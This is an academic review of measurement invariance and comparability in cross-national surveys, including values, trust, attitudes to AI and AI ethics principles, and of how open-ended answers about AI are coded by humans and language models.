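Welzel and colleagues propose judging a country score by its relationships with other variables, which applies the idea of a nomological network to countries. If countries with higher emancipative values are also more democratic, as theory predicts, the score probably measures what it should. They report that non-invariance does not affect these relationships.

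A simple calculation shows what a successful prediction can establish. Let a country's observed score be its true average plus a bias:

*m*(*g*) = *μ*(*g*) + *b*(*g*)

Suppose true averages vary across countries with a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.80 with a measure of democracy. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.5, the observed correlation depends on what the bias correlates with.

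| Bias | Observed correlation with democracy |
|---|---|
| None | .80 |
| Unrelated to values or democracy | .72 |
| Rises in step with democracy | .91 |
| Falls in step with democracy | .45 |

In the second row, the biased score still predicts democracy well, but if the averages and biases are normally distributed, it will put about 15% of country pairs in the wrong order. In the third row, bias makes the score look more valid than a perfect measure would. Even if true values had no relationship with democracy, this kind of bias would produce a correlation of 0.45 between the score and democracy.

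The third row is plausible. If people in less democratic countries are more cautious about expressing unconventional opinions to an interviewer, their emancipative scores would be too low, and the error would strengthen the correlation that researchers use as evidence of validity.

*The mismeasure of comparability* reports a more detailed simulation with similar results. Unequal intercepts made country-level correlations weaker and less stable. They inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction. The paper is a commentary on Kusano and colleagues (2025), who favour correlations with outside measures over strict invariance requirements.

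Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, reach the same conclusion from simulations, earlier research on intelligence and response styles, and World Values Survey data on the choice index. Sokolov had found this component comparable, but the two findings are compatible because a bias that shifts all three of its questions together can leave them looking invariant.

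Meuleman and colleagues add that validating scores in this way assumes what it should establish. Correlating national scores with democracy requires placing all the countries on a single scale, which is only meaningful if the scores are comparable. The objection may be too strong if it means the correlation is worthless, because a correlation of 0.72 across 60 countries would be hard to explain if the scores were mostly noise.

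The correlation can't justify a comparison between two particular countries. Raising one country's score by a standard deviation would barely change a correlation across 60 countries, but it would distort every comparison with that country. The correlation is therefore much better evidence for a general claim, such as that more emancipative societies tend to be more democratic, than for the claim that Japan is slightly more emancipative than Germany.

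### What happens when researchers average over a country

Welzel's group also argues that invariance tests are done at the wrong level, because they use individuals' answers while comparative researchers mostly use national averages. Averaging reduces random error, but not an error shared by everyone in a country. If answers contain random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 1,500 answers has a standard error of about 0.04. But if a translation raises everyone's answer by 0.3 points, the average will be 0.3 points too high however many people answer.

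Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, examined how much this matters in practice, using questions about trust instead of values. His data came from 546,954 people in 39 countries over 11 rounds of the European Social Survey. Three questions were about trust in other people, and three were about trust in parliament, politicians and the legal system.

Scalar invariance failed across countries. Bratt then estimated country scores using alignment, which allows for unequal loadings and intercepts, and compared them with simple averages of the answers. Within each round, the two sets of scores correlated at .994 or more for social trust and .983 or more for political trust. For these questions, the adjustments hardly changed how countries compared overall on trust.

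Bratt points out that correlations this high can still hide large errors for one or two countries. The simple averages also had narrower confidence intervals than the adjusted scores, so they made countries look more clearly different. The two methods sometimes agreed less when he compared scores for the same country over time. For political trust, the correlation was .904 in the United Kingdom and .786 in Belgium.

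The alignment results varied somewhat between rounds. Among the 12 countries that took part in every round, Bratt repeatedly found unequal loadings in France for the question about whether people are fair, and in Finland for trust in the legal system. Many other loadings and intercepts looked unequal in some rounds but not in others. A researcher with data from only one round could easily mistake a chance result for a lasting cultural difference.

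In the tenth round, during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviewers with self-completed questionnaires, which allowed a test with a known source of bias. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, while countries that kept interviewers had no such drop. Bratt attributes the drop to people giving more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Countries chose their own method, so other differences between them could have contributed, but the recovery in the next round makes his explanation convincing.

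The invariance analysis did not detect the problem. Bratt compared the share of loadings and intercepts that alignment identified as unequal in 23 countries:

| | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social trust | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The measurements looked more comparable in the tenth round than in the ninth or eleventh. Removing the interviewer probably lowered the answers to all the questions together, as a real fall in trust would.

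This result also means that high correlations between simple and adjusted scores don't show that either set is correct. In the tenth round the correlations were .995 for social trust and .994 for political trust, about as high as in other rounds, because both sets of scores contained the same error. The correlations show only that faults in single questions mattered little.

### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

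Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) reject the requirement of measurement invariance. Bratt quotes their view that invariance testing should not replace "the difficult non-statistical task of demonstrating measurement equivalence". One of their arguments is that a question can work differently in two countries for reasons that are part of the construct being measured.

In the earlier example of three privacy questions, only the third drew higher answers in country B than in country A. A partial invariance model therefore treats that question as faulty and estimates no difference in concern. But suppose the third question is about government surveillance, and people in B really are more worried about it. The simple average, which is 0.2 higher in B, would then fairly summarize how worried people are about the three issues, and the statistical correction would remove a real difference.

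A bad translation could produce the same answers, in which case the correction would be right. Researchers need evidence from outside the model, such as cognitive interviews or a review of the translation, to tell whether the translation is at fault. The argument is convincing against a rule that forbids comparing averages whenever a test fails, but much less so as a reason to publish averages without finding out why the test failed.

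Partial invariance has another drawback when a study compares many countries. If a researcher frees one question for Poland and a different one for Austria, the comparison of Germany with Poland depends on different questions from the comparison of Germany with Austria. Simple averages avoid this problem but include any faulty questions.

Other critics worry about how invariance testing affects research. Funder and Gardiner (2024), whom Bratt also quotes, call the prohibitive tone of the debate "unhelpful, unscientific, and discouraging". They fear that researchers who collect data in several countries will have a harder time than those who study only students on their own campus and never have to address invariance. Journals could avoid this by asking researchers to test for invariance and report the result honestly, without requiring a pass for publication.

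Kusano and colleagues argue that strict invariance requirements can hide the differences that cross-cultural psychologists want to study. Many of these requirements come from work on selecting students and employees, where a test should not favour one group over another among equally able people. A researcher studying culture may have no reason to remove group differences, but still needs to know whether people in two countries have different values or only use the answer scale differently. Methods from selection research can help with that.

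Boehnke, in *Measurement Invariance*, objects to the common practice of deleting questions that fail the test because, like decentering, it can remove what is distinctive about a culture. He proposes a more radical strategy for preserving local content. *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* takes a middle position. It first looks for a suitable model within each culture, then tests whether the models are equivalent, and treats a fully invariant scale as an ideal rather than a condition for doing the study.

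Researchers can also report non-invariance as an additional source of uncertainty. In the privacy example, the differences between B and A on the three questions are 0, 0 and 0.6, which average 0.2. If these questions are a sample from the many that researchers could have asked about privacy, the choice of questions alone gives that average a standard error of 0.2, as large as the difference itself. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by asking more questions, but not by interviewing more people.

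## What tests of AI attitude and AI ethics surveys across groups have found

Researchers have tested scales of general approval of AI for invariance more often than scales of separate principles such as fairness or privacy. A general scale needs only a few short statements, while a survey of five principles needs several questions about each. Results for the general scales are mixed, and even invariance across two countries would not show that a principle means the same thing in both.

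### General attitudes across countries

Talik and colleagues tested the AI attitude scale AIAS-4 in Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found support for configural and partial metric invariance but not scalar invariance. The configural result is weaker than its perfect fit suggests, because they added an extra link between two statements to the model after finding it in the Polish data. With that link, the model estimates nine quantities from only ten variances and covariances in each country, so it had little chance of fitting poorly.

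The statement with the unequal loading is about AI being positive for humanity, while the other three are about the respondent's own life, work and future use of AI. Talik and colleagues suggest that people may have one attitude to AI in their own lives and another to its effect on humanity. They recommend leaving the statement out of cross-cultural research, or rewriting it after studying how people in each country understand it.

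Translation may also have contributed. The Polish version of the statement adds a phrase about AI bringing benefits to humanity, which might make an abstract statement more concrete. Answers to the statement correlated with the rest of the scale at 0.84 in Poland, 0.79 in the United States and 0.73 in the United Kingdom. In the survey by Carroll and colleagues, which had no Polish participants, the statement had the lowest loading of the four (0.589, against 0.765 to 0.864). These results are consistent with a translation effect but don't establish one.

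The Polish answers are also more recent than the British and American ones, because the Polish team translated its statements from the 2023 article that introduced the scale and reported the British and American data. People's experience of AI changed quickly in those years, so some of the apparent difference between countries could be due to when people answered.

A larger study, *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* by Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, had a better result. It measured people's confidence that they can learn to use AI, a narrower construct than approval. The study asked five questions in 17 surveys with 20,173 responses, but several surveys took place only in Finland. The comparison of 12 countries on six continents included 13,796 people.

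| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | .989 | .109 |
| Metric | .988 | .087 |
| Scalar | .979 | .097 |
| Strict | .958 | .116 |

Oksanen and colleagues accepted scalar invariance and rejected strict invariance. The scalar model passed narrowly, with a drop in CFI of .009 against their limit of .01. It would have failed under the limit of .002 that Meade, Johnson and Braddy recommended. The configural model's RMSEA was also above .10, a limit that Oksanen and colleagues had already relaxed because of the number of countries.

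Narrowly passing the test is enough for some comparisons but not others. On a scale from 5 to 35, average confidence ranged from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil, and small differences in intercepts could not plausibly explain that 9.4-point gap. But Australia, Ireland and Finland averaged 21.8, 21.7 and 21.6, and an intercept difference of 0.2 on a single question would be enough to change their order.

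Part of the gap between Brazil and Japan may still come from the way people answer. All five statements begin with "I'm confident in my ability", so a habit of agreeing would raise every answer, and the test might not detect it. A Japanese habit of choosing the midpoint is a less likely explanation. The Japanese average was 3.86 per question, just below the midpoint of 4, so that habit would have made Japanese respondents look more confident than they were. The samples also matter. Oksanen and colleagues report that the samples from Brazil and South Africa, which had the two highest averages, leaned towards people with more education and better access to digital technology.

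Within Finland, the scale reached strict invariance across five samples, and also when the same workers answered it again about half a year later. As with Schwartz's values in the European Social Survey, answers were easier to compare within a country than between countries.

### Scales that changed in translation

Other researchers have translated an attitude scale and checked it in one country. This can show that a question works badly there, but showing that it works differently elsewhere requires data from a second country.

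Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, gave a Japanese version of the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) to 3,689 people. The original scale has 20 statements, some positive and some negative. One negative statement, "Organizations use AI unethically", had a loading of 0.17, meaning general negativity about AI explained about 3% of the variation in answers to it. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the statement and allowed some similarly worded ones to correlate for reasons other than the attitudes being measured. The comparative fit index (CFI), a measure of how well the model fits the data, then rose from .884 to .943.

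Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the statement measures trust in institutions more than attitudes to AI, and that Japanese people think about trust differently from people in English-speaking countries. Someone may well like AI and distrust the companies that use it. But this could be true anywhere, and the researchers did not run a multigroup test, so the cultural part of their explanation is a guess. Removing the statement also leaves ethics researchers without a direct question about whether organisations behave ethically.

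It is also unclear which way the negative half of the Japanese scale is scored. People with higher scores on it reported less distrust of AI, which makes sense only if a high score means a less negative attitude. Yet Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret its correlation with education as showing that less educated people are more negative, which requires the opposite scoring. Researchers would need to find out which direction is correct before comparing these scores with another country's.

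Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, kept all 12 statements of another scale, ATTARI-12, when they translated it into Chinese, but found a different structure from the original. The scale covers thoughts, feelings and behaviour, so they tried a model with those three factors. Among 920 students at a Chinese university, the three factors were almost perfectly correlated. A two-factor model fitted better, with the six favourable statements in one factor and the six unfavourable statements in the other.

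Li and colleagues argue that students organise their opinions of AI by positive and negative feeling. A habit of agreeing could produce the same result. Suppose *η* is a student's attitude to AI and *a* is her unrelated tendency to agree with any statement. Her answers to the favourable statements then reflect *η* + *a*. Once the researcher reverses the scores of the unfavourable ones, they reflect *η* − *a*. The correlation between the two factors is

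(Var(*η*) − Var(*a*)) / (Var(*η*) + Var(*a*))

The correlations were 0.47 and 0.61 in the two halves of the sample. Even if students had only one attitude to AI, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of content would produce these figures if its variance were between a quarter and just over a third of the attitude's variance. Li and colleagues excluded people who gave the same answer to every question, but this removes only the most extreme cases.

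The scale was comparable between male and female students at the scalar level. The result was slightly less clear for science and humanities students, because the chi-square test was significant even though CFI fell by only .005. Neither result is evidence about whether the scale is comparable between China and other countries.

### Men and women in Spain

Groups within one country can also answer differently. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and Gender Differences Among Spanish Emerging Adults*, Gomez-Baya, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Garcia-Moro (2026) gave AIAS-4 to 407 university students in Andalusia, 63% of them women. On average, men rated all four statements higher than women did.

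| Statement | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.34 | 6.57 | 1.23 |
| AI will improve my work | 5.78 | 6.57 | 0.79 |
| I will use AI in the future | 7.06 | 7.65 | 0.59 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.67 | 6.70 | 1.03 |

The loadings were equal for men and women, but scalar invariance failed. Gomez-Baya and colleagues base the failure on a chi-square test (*p* = .004) and don't report the change in CFI. Their chi-square values imply that CFI fell from .998 to .987, so the model also narrowly fails the usual limit of a .01 drop.

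The test doesn't support the paper's conclusion that measurement bias, and not a real difference in attitude, explains why women appeared more sceptical. If the loadings are similar, equal intercepts would produce gaps between men and women of about the same size on every statement. The gaps range from 0.59 to 1.23, so at least one statement works differently for men and women. This doesn't show that their attitudes are the same, since men were more positive on all four statements. Removing the statement about improving one's life, which has the largest gap, would reduce the average gap only from 0.91 to 0.80.

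Men might still be more likely to choose high numbers whatever the question, which could explain the whole difference. But the test would not detect this tendency, so a failed test is not evidence that men have it.

The statement about future use stands out in both this study and the one by Talik and colleagues. Of the four statements, it had the smallest gap between Spanish men and women, the largest gap between Americans and Poles, and the highest average in all four countries. People may expect to use AI because their jobs will require it, whether or not they approve of it, and that expectation probably varies between groups for different reasons than approval does.

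### One question in 24 countries

The World Values Survey covers many more countries but includes a single general question about AI, whether it is good or bad for humanity. This question is similar to the AIAS-4 statement whose loading differed between Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from the survey's eighth wave, with 40,960 respondents in 24 national samples.

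Researchers cannot test loadings or intercepts with only one question. Flanders and Nungsari acknowledge that the survey's shared codebook does not establish that the national translations are equivalent. There are also signs that interviewers or questionnaires handled the answer options differently across countries. Overall, 4,730 respondents chose the option that they had not heard of AI, but none in Morocco or Singapore did.

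The treatment of these respondents can change how regions compare. Flanders and Nungsari sorted the countries into three groups according to their values.

| Group | Had an opinion | Favourable, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional (4 countries) | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Mixed (10 countries) | 87.0% | 57.3% |
| Secular-emancipative (10 countries) | 94.2% | 61.0% |

The middle column leaves out people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer. Among people with an opinion, the religious-traditional group (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) is the most favourable. Multiplying the two columns roughly gives the favourable share of everyone in the comparison, including people who had not heard of AI. The secular group is ahead on that measure, at about 57% compared with 54%. Both measures are valid, but only the first suggests that religious countries are the most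 enthusiastic about AI.

Flanders and Nungsari mainly study how values relate to opinions of AI. They divided respondents into 11 profiles based on their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The share with a favourable opinion of AI ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across profiles, and the profiles accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual opinions.

Belief that science and technology improve the world was the strongest predictor of a favourable opinion, but its strength varied between groups of countries. In the secular group, a respondent one standard deviation above her country's average on this belief was about 14 percentage points more likely to be favourable. The difference was 8 points in the mixed group. In the religious-traditional group, the relationship was slightly negative, though the estimate was imprecise.

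The association between secular values, meaning distance from religious authority and inherited moral obligations, and opinions of AI may change direction between profiles. Secular values were associated with favourable opinions in a profile of moderately secular, socially open people, but seemed to be associated with unfavourable ones in a profile of people who trust institutions and join many organisations. This result is only suggestive, because the overall test for differences between profiles was not significant for secular values in the main analysis, although it was significant in two of three alternative ways of forming the profiles. The variation in the effect of optimism about science was the only result that held in every check.

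Differences like these could be real or could come from the question. Suppose a person's approval of AI is *η* = *b*(*g*)*v*, where *v* is her score on some value and *b*(*g*) is how strongly that value affects approval in group *g*. Her expected answer is then

*τ*(*g*) + *λ*(*g*)*b*(*g*)*v*

A survey with one question about AI can estimate only the product *λ*(*g*)*b*(*g*), where *b*(*g*) is the effect of optimism about science on approval of AI in group *g*, and *λ*(*g*) is the question's loading, or how strongly answers to it reflect approval. If the product is twice as large in one group as in another, the effect may be twice as large there, or the loading may be. Three or four questions about AI would allow a test of whether the loadings are equal. A change in the product's sign is harder to explain by loadings, because people in one group would have to answer the question more negatively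 the more they approved of AI. Differences between groups could also come from the value scores, which Flanders and Nungsari did not test for invariance.

### Why comparable approval is not enough

A scale of general approval of AI could pass every test of comparability across groups and still provide no evidence about fairness or autonomy, because it has no questions about them. People in two countries might understand "AI will improve my life" in the same way, even if people in one country think of fairness as equal treatment and people in the other think of it as reward for merit.

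Approval of AI may not be closely related to opinions about the principles, which would make it less useful as evidence of those opinions. Carroll and colleagues measured participants' general attitude to AI before the choice experiment, then grouped them by which principles influenced their choices. Neither attitude nor self-rated knowledge of AI predicted which group a person belonged to, so enthusiasts were about as likely as sceptics to prioritise privacy.

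If a translated scale measuring approval of AI works well with a particular panel and answer format, the panel and format are less likely to be the reason when a fairness scale using them fails. The fairness questions still need testing.

### Questionnaires about principles

Saatci (2025), in *AI and Ethics*, developed a scale for five principles: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and human oversight. Saatci piloted it with 112 people, then surveyed 417 people in Turkey, India and the United Kingdom who worked in sectors such as healthcare, finance and manufacturing. Saatci checked the scale's structure with exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis, and reports that the concerns people prioritised differed significantly between countries and sectors. Saatci does not mention an invariance test in the abstract.

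Factor analysis of the combined sample would not be a substitute, because differences between countries can create correlations that don't exist within any of them. Suppose answers to a privacy question and a fairness question are uncorrelated within each of two equally large national samples, and each has a standard deviation of 1. If one country averages 3 on both questions and the other averages 5, the answers will correlate at 0.5 in the combined data. A researcher could mistake this for evidence of a shared attitude behind both answers, when it comes entirely from the gap between the countries.

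Eryilmaz (2026), in *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*, compared 127 people from 11 countries, an average of fewer than 12 per country. They answered a survey sent through an association of European professional societies. The survey had only one statement for each of its 12 topics, which included accountability, social justice and environmental harm, so it was impossible to test each topic for invariance.

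Many of the statements are also about what AI is like now rather than what people value. One is that AI is "inclusive, unbiased, and free from discrimination", and a person might disagree because she cares a great deal about fairness or simply because she has read about a biased hiring tool. Another statement combines a question about giving AI systems a "personality" with a claim about the lawful use of data, so it isn't clear which part people answered.

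Eryilmaz reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.98 for 12 statements, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 between them. This would be surprising for such varied topics. Some of the statements praise AI and others criticise it, so unless Eryilmaz reversed the scores for the critical ones before calculating alpha, people who agreed that AI serves human welfare also tended to agree that it damages emotional experience. That would look more like a habit of agreeing than awareness of ethics.

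The differences between countries are also weak evidence. Country accounted for 12.5% of the variation in answers on emotional harm and 11.3% on accountability, which Eryilmaz describes as moderate effects. With samples this small, chance would produce about 8% on average even if opinions were identical everywhere. The main statistical test also doesn't match the survey's design. Its degrees of freedom correspond to two outcomes and 12 groups, but the survey had 12 statements and 11 countries.

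### What the choice experiment can and cannot compare

Carroll and colleagues' experiment is stronger in several respects, because it covered all 11 of Jobin's principles and its forced-choice format limits some response styles. Each participant made 11 choices between two AI systems for a single purpose (medical treatment, bank loans or education).

What the AI was used for mattered almost as much as the country. The weight for non-maleficence was 0.24 higher in medicine than in finance, while the gap between Australia and China was 0.32. Justice and fairness mattered most in finance, where people could be unfairly refused loans. A country comparison based only on medical AI might therefore not apply to finance.

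When Carroll and colleagues grouped people by their choices, they found four classes.

| Class | Share | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically disengaged | 47% | Little preference among principles, except a slight one for responsibility |
| Balanced moderates | 32% | Moderate preferences for most principles |
| Privacy-centric | 13% | Very strong preference for privacy |
| Safety-conscious | 8% | Very strong preference for non-maleficence |

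The name of the largest class may be misleading. Each system displayed four principles, so someone who cared strongly and equally about all eleven would have no reason to prefer either system and would choose more or less at random. Someone who cared about none of them, didn't understand the descriptions, or wanted to finish quickly would do the same. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many people in this class trust institutions to oversee AI. The small weight for responsibility (0.10) slightly supports this.

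The estimates imply that about 64% of Chinese participants belonged to the largest class, whose choices showed no clear pattern, compared with 50% of Americans, 40% of Germans and 35% of Australians. This difference may partly explain China's lower weights. The experiment can't show whether people in this class were indifferent, equally committed to everything or inattentive.

The same difficulty arises whenever two groups seem to have the same priorities but differ in intensity. If one system has privacy and the other has solidarity in its place, and they are otherwise the same, the probability of choosing the one with privacy is

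1 / (1 + e^(−*μβ*))

where *β* is how much the person prefers privacy to solidarity and *μ* is how consistently she chooses. The experiment estimates only the product *μβ*, so halving either one would change the predicted choices in exactly the same way.

Carroll and colleagues' statistical test compared a model with the same weights everywhere against separate models for each country. They could have added a model in between, in which the countries share the same preferences but differ in *μ*. If it fitted as well as the separate models, differences in consistency alone could explain the results. Including a price would also have helped, because the ratio of the privacy weight to the price weight shows how much people would pay for privacy, and *μ* cancels out of it. Researchers would then have to allow for differences in income, but these are much easier to measure than differences in consistency.

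Neither step would show whether people understood the principles in the same way. Participants saw each principle as a heading with two or three short points. The points for justice and fairness were fair operation, preventing discrimination and the right to appeal, and a preference for the principle could come from any of them. The problem is greater for freedom and autonomy, whose points are freedom of expression, consent and protection from manipulation. Germans might value the principle for consent and Americans for free expression, yet both groups could give it equal weight. All three points under privacy, by contrast, are about protecting users' privacy and data.

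Some headings also changed meaning in translation, although the team used back-translation. The Chinese heading for non-maleficence, 无恶意, means "without malice", but a company can build a dangerous system without malice. The heading for freedom and autonomy uses 自治, which usually refers to self-government, as in an autonomous region; 自主 would be closer to personal autonomy. The German heading for justice and fairness begins with *Recht*, which means law or a right, but the usual word for justice is *Gerechtigkeit*.

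Non-maleficence had one of the largest gaps between countries, with a weight of 0.361 in Australia and 0.039 in China, so the translation of its heading could matter. The Chinese points beneath the heading were close to the English, including one about avoiding even unintended harm, so participants who read them should have understood the principle correctly. Researchers could test the heading's effect by showing a different one to a random half of a new Chinese sample. If that half gave the principle a substantially higher weight than the other half, the translation would be responsible for part of the gap.

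None of these three studies of AI principles tested a full set of principles for invariance in representative national samples. Such a test would be feasible, because the Korean AT-EAI questionnaire covers five principles with 17 questions, few enough to add to a survey like the one Oksanen and colleagues ran in 12 countries. The test would first show whether the five factors found among Korean and Turkish students also appear in the general population.

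## Sorting open-ended answers into value categories

Carroll and colleagues' participants chose between principles that researchers had listed in advance. In an interview, people can say what they want from AI in their own words, and can mention things that no list includes. Researchers still have to sort the answers into categories before comparing countries. The resulting percentages depend on the question, the follow-up questions, the codebook (the list of categories and their definitions) and the coder (the person or program that applies the codebook).

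### From an interview to a percentage

Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview during one week in December 2025. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 participants from 159 countries, who spoke 70 languages. Claude conducted the interviews, and classifiers built on Claude sorted the transcripts.

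The interviewer asked everyone the same core questions and made up its own follow-ups. One core question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Another was about how AI might develop in ways contrary to the person's vision or values. The classifiers assigned each person one main hope but counted every concern in their answers, an average of 2.3 per person. The most common concerns were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Surveillance and privacy (13.1%) and bias and discrimination (about 5%) were less common.

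Follow-up questions can change how a person is classified. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the AI interviewer asked what that would allow, they explained that they wanted more time with their families. If the interviewer probed less skilfully in Korean than in English, Koreans would look more interested in work than they are. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) note in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that Anthropic did not specify the prompts or hypotheses behind the follow-ups. They also argue that an AI interviewer misses unspoken signals that a human would notice. Still, one program with one set of instructions should vary less than hundreds of human interviewers would, although it may not interview equally well in 70 languages.

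A participant who published their own transcript as *anthropic research subject #80,508* told the interviewer that they always felt in control with a particular programming tool. The interviewer replied that control seemed really important to the participant, and later called it central to their vision. The participant had raised control first and clearly cared about it, but the interviewer's emphasis may have led them to say more about it. That would make someone categorizing the transcript more likely to record a concern about autonomy.

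The same participant brought up mental health only when the interviewer asked, at the end, whether they had anything to add. They described a chatbot that had once encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, leaving them in a bad state for days. Anthropic's list of concerns comes from answers to the question about unwelcome developments, so it may not include this one. A separate part of the study counted what people said anywhere in the same interviews and found that 37% raised unreliability, ten points more than in the list of concerns. The two counts define unreliability somewhat differently.

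According to *Compacting*, an essay about the study, Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and discarded about 32,000 interviews as spam, unserious or extremely short before counting the answers. If people write shorter answers in some languages, this rule would remove more interviews in those languages. *What do you want from AI?*, another commentary, reports that 97.6% of participants gave a substantive answer about their hopes and 88.1% about their concerns. Someone with no concerns and someone who wants to finish the interview can give the same answer. This ambiguity matters when comparing regions, because the share with no concern was 18% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in North America.

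### What each code includes

Anthropic grouped similar answers into categories instead of starting from a list of principles like Jobin's. *Compacting* quotes Anthropic's methods appendix, which attributes the categories to a "bottom-up clustering algorithm". This lets participants influence the codebook, but not equally. North America and Western Europe supplied about 38,000 of the interviews and North Africa about 1,000, so a concern common only in North Africa might be too rare overall to form its own cluster.

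The surveillance and privacy code covers mass surveillance, privacy violations, data exploitation, authoritarian control, tracking and profiling. Most of these are things that governments and companies do. The people Ollier-Malaterre interviewed in China mainly wanted privacy from relatives, colleagues and supervisors. A worry about a mother reading her son's chats would fit "privacy violations", but a coder might overlook it because it looks less like the other examples. The code would also apply to a person who fears authoritarian government but doesn't mind sharing her data.

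Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, took their codebook from existing theory instead. They analysed 1,500 open-ended answers in PRISM, a dataset from a late 2023 survey of English-speaking crowdworkers. The 75 countries often cited as the source of these answers are participants' countries of birth. The 1,396 PRISM participants in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lived in only 35 countries.

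Each person wrote two to five sentences telling an AI model how to behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted these instructions with an adapted version of ValueCompass, a scheme based on Schwartz's theory of values. They coded a request for a value as 1, a request for its opposite as −1 and a mixed or unclear mention as 0. A simple count of mentions would have grouped the 131 people who wanted human-like behaviour with the 76 who rejected it.

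Only 2% of PRISM participants asked for privacy, while 13.1% of people in Anthropic's interviews raised it. The samples differ and the answers are two years apart, but the questions alone could explain much of the gap. PRISM asked people to instruct a model, which likely made them think about accuracy and tone, whereas Anthropic asked how AI could go wrong, which is more likely to bring surveillance to mind. Since people were answering these narrower questions, neither percentage estimates how many of them care about privacy.

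The number of people who appear to value autonomy depends even more on the codebook. Only one PRISM participant received a positive code for autonomy, but 18% opposed AI being "influential", a code that includes wanting the model to leave decisions to the human. Jobin and colleagues put freedom from manipulation under freedom and autonomy, so many of these people would count as caring about autonomy under their scheme. Not all of them would, because Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also used the "influential" code for complaints that a model was biased.

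### What people meant by truthfulness

Truthfulness was by far the most common request in PRISM, at 49%. The next most common value, which combines helpfulness, friendship and love, reached 23%. Most people who wanted truthfulness simply used words like "factual", "correct" or "accurate". Those who explained themselves wanted different things:

- claims with reliable sources
- the consensus of experts
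- scientific or fact-checked information
- all sides of an issue, so that users could form their own opinion
- facts that are unpopular or that political correctness might suppress

These requests can conflict. When most experts agree and a vocal minority does not, a model can report the consensus, give every side equal weight or defend the minority. Each choice would satisfy some of the 49% and annoy others. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many people held each view. The majority wrote only a word or two about truth and may have had any of these views in mind.

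A finer codebook would put some of these people in different categories. *PRISM-X* (2026) has separate clusters for factual truthfulness, honesty, general correctness and relevance, and reliability combined with admitting uncertainty. Splitting a category usually makes each part less common, so truthfulness might no longer rank first if a researcher split it but not the other values. The 49% therefore depends partly on how broad the category is.

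Regional comparisons have the same weakness. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, Latin American participants were about 13 percentage points less likely to request truthfulness. They may care less about it, or the researchers may have coded their requests for sources or several viewpoints under another value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that such differences might disappear if researchers asked about the values directly.

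### Agreement between coders

Researchers usually check coding by having two people code the same answers independently. Cohen's kappa adjusts their agreement for chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance.

The adjustment for chance agreement matters most for rare codes. Suppose two coders each apply a privacy code to 5% of answers and agree on 95% of all answers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. Most of the coders' agreement is on answers that neither marks as privacy, and only half of the answers that one coder marks as privacy are also marked by the other.

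In the PRISM study, one human coder worked through the whole dataset and another through a 10% sample. Kappa between them, averaged over the categories, was 0.49. They disagreed particularly about the code for helpfulness, friendship and love. Overlap with the code for utility may explain this, since the researchers describe requests for a "helpful" model under both.

In the German study *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), two survey researchers sorted 5,072 answers into 22 categories with a kappa of 0.91. Members of a survey panel had given their reasons for taking part, with a separate line for each reason, so most answers contained a single idea. PRISM participants wrote paragraphs averaging 40 words about everything they wanted from AI. Much of the difference in agreement probably comes from the questions rather than the coders' skill.

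Coders can agree closely on a category that isn't valid. Two coders could easily place both "be accurate" and "tell unpopular truths" under truthfulness, even though these are different requests. Overall accuracy can also be high when accuracy in one language is low. If 80% of the answers are in English and 20% are in Korean, and a coder categorizes 90% of the English answers and 60% of the Korean ones correctly, the overall accuracy is 84%.

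### Language models as coders

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also had a language model code the PRISM answers. Its agreement with human coding was 0.55 on the 10% sample and 0.51 on the full dataset, about the same as agreement between the two humans. The researcher who coded the full dataset had already seen the model's results, which may have raised these figures slightly. Nine of the ten most common values were the same in the model's and the researcher's coding, but the model applied codes more liberally, so its counts were higher.

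The model did worse when it had to build its own codebook while reading the answers one after another. Its categories were useful at first, then became too broad or repetitive, and it rarely corrected them.

Von der Heyde and colleagues compared three models from 2024: GPT-4o, a small Llama model and Mistral NeMo. They tested prompts with only the category names, with definitions added, and with one example added per category. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o by training it further on answers that people had already coded. Only the fine-tuned model performed satisfactorily. Without fine-tuning, the models were more accurate for some categories than others, which changed how common each reason appeared to be.

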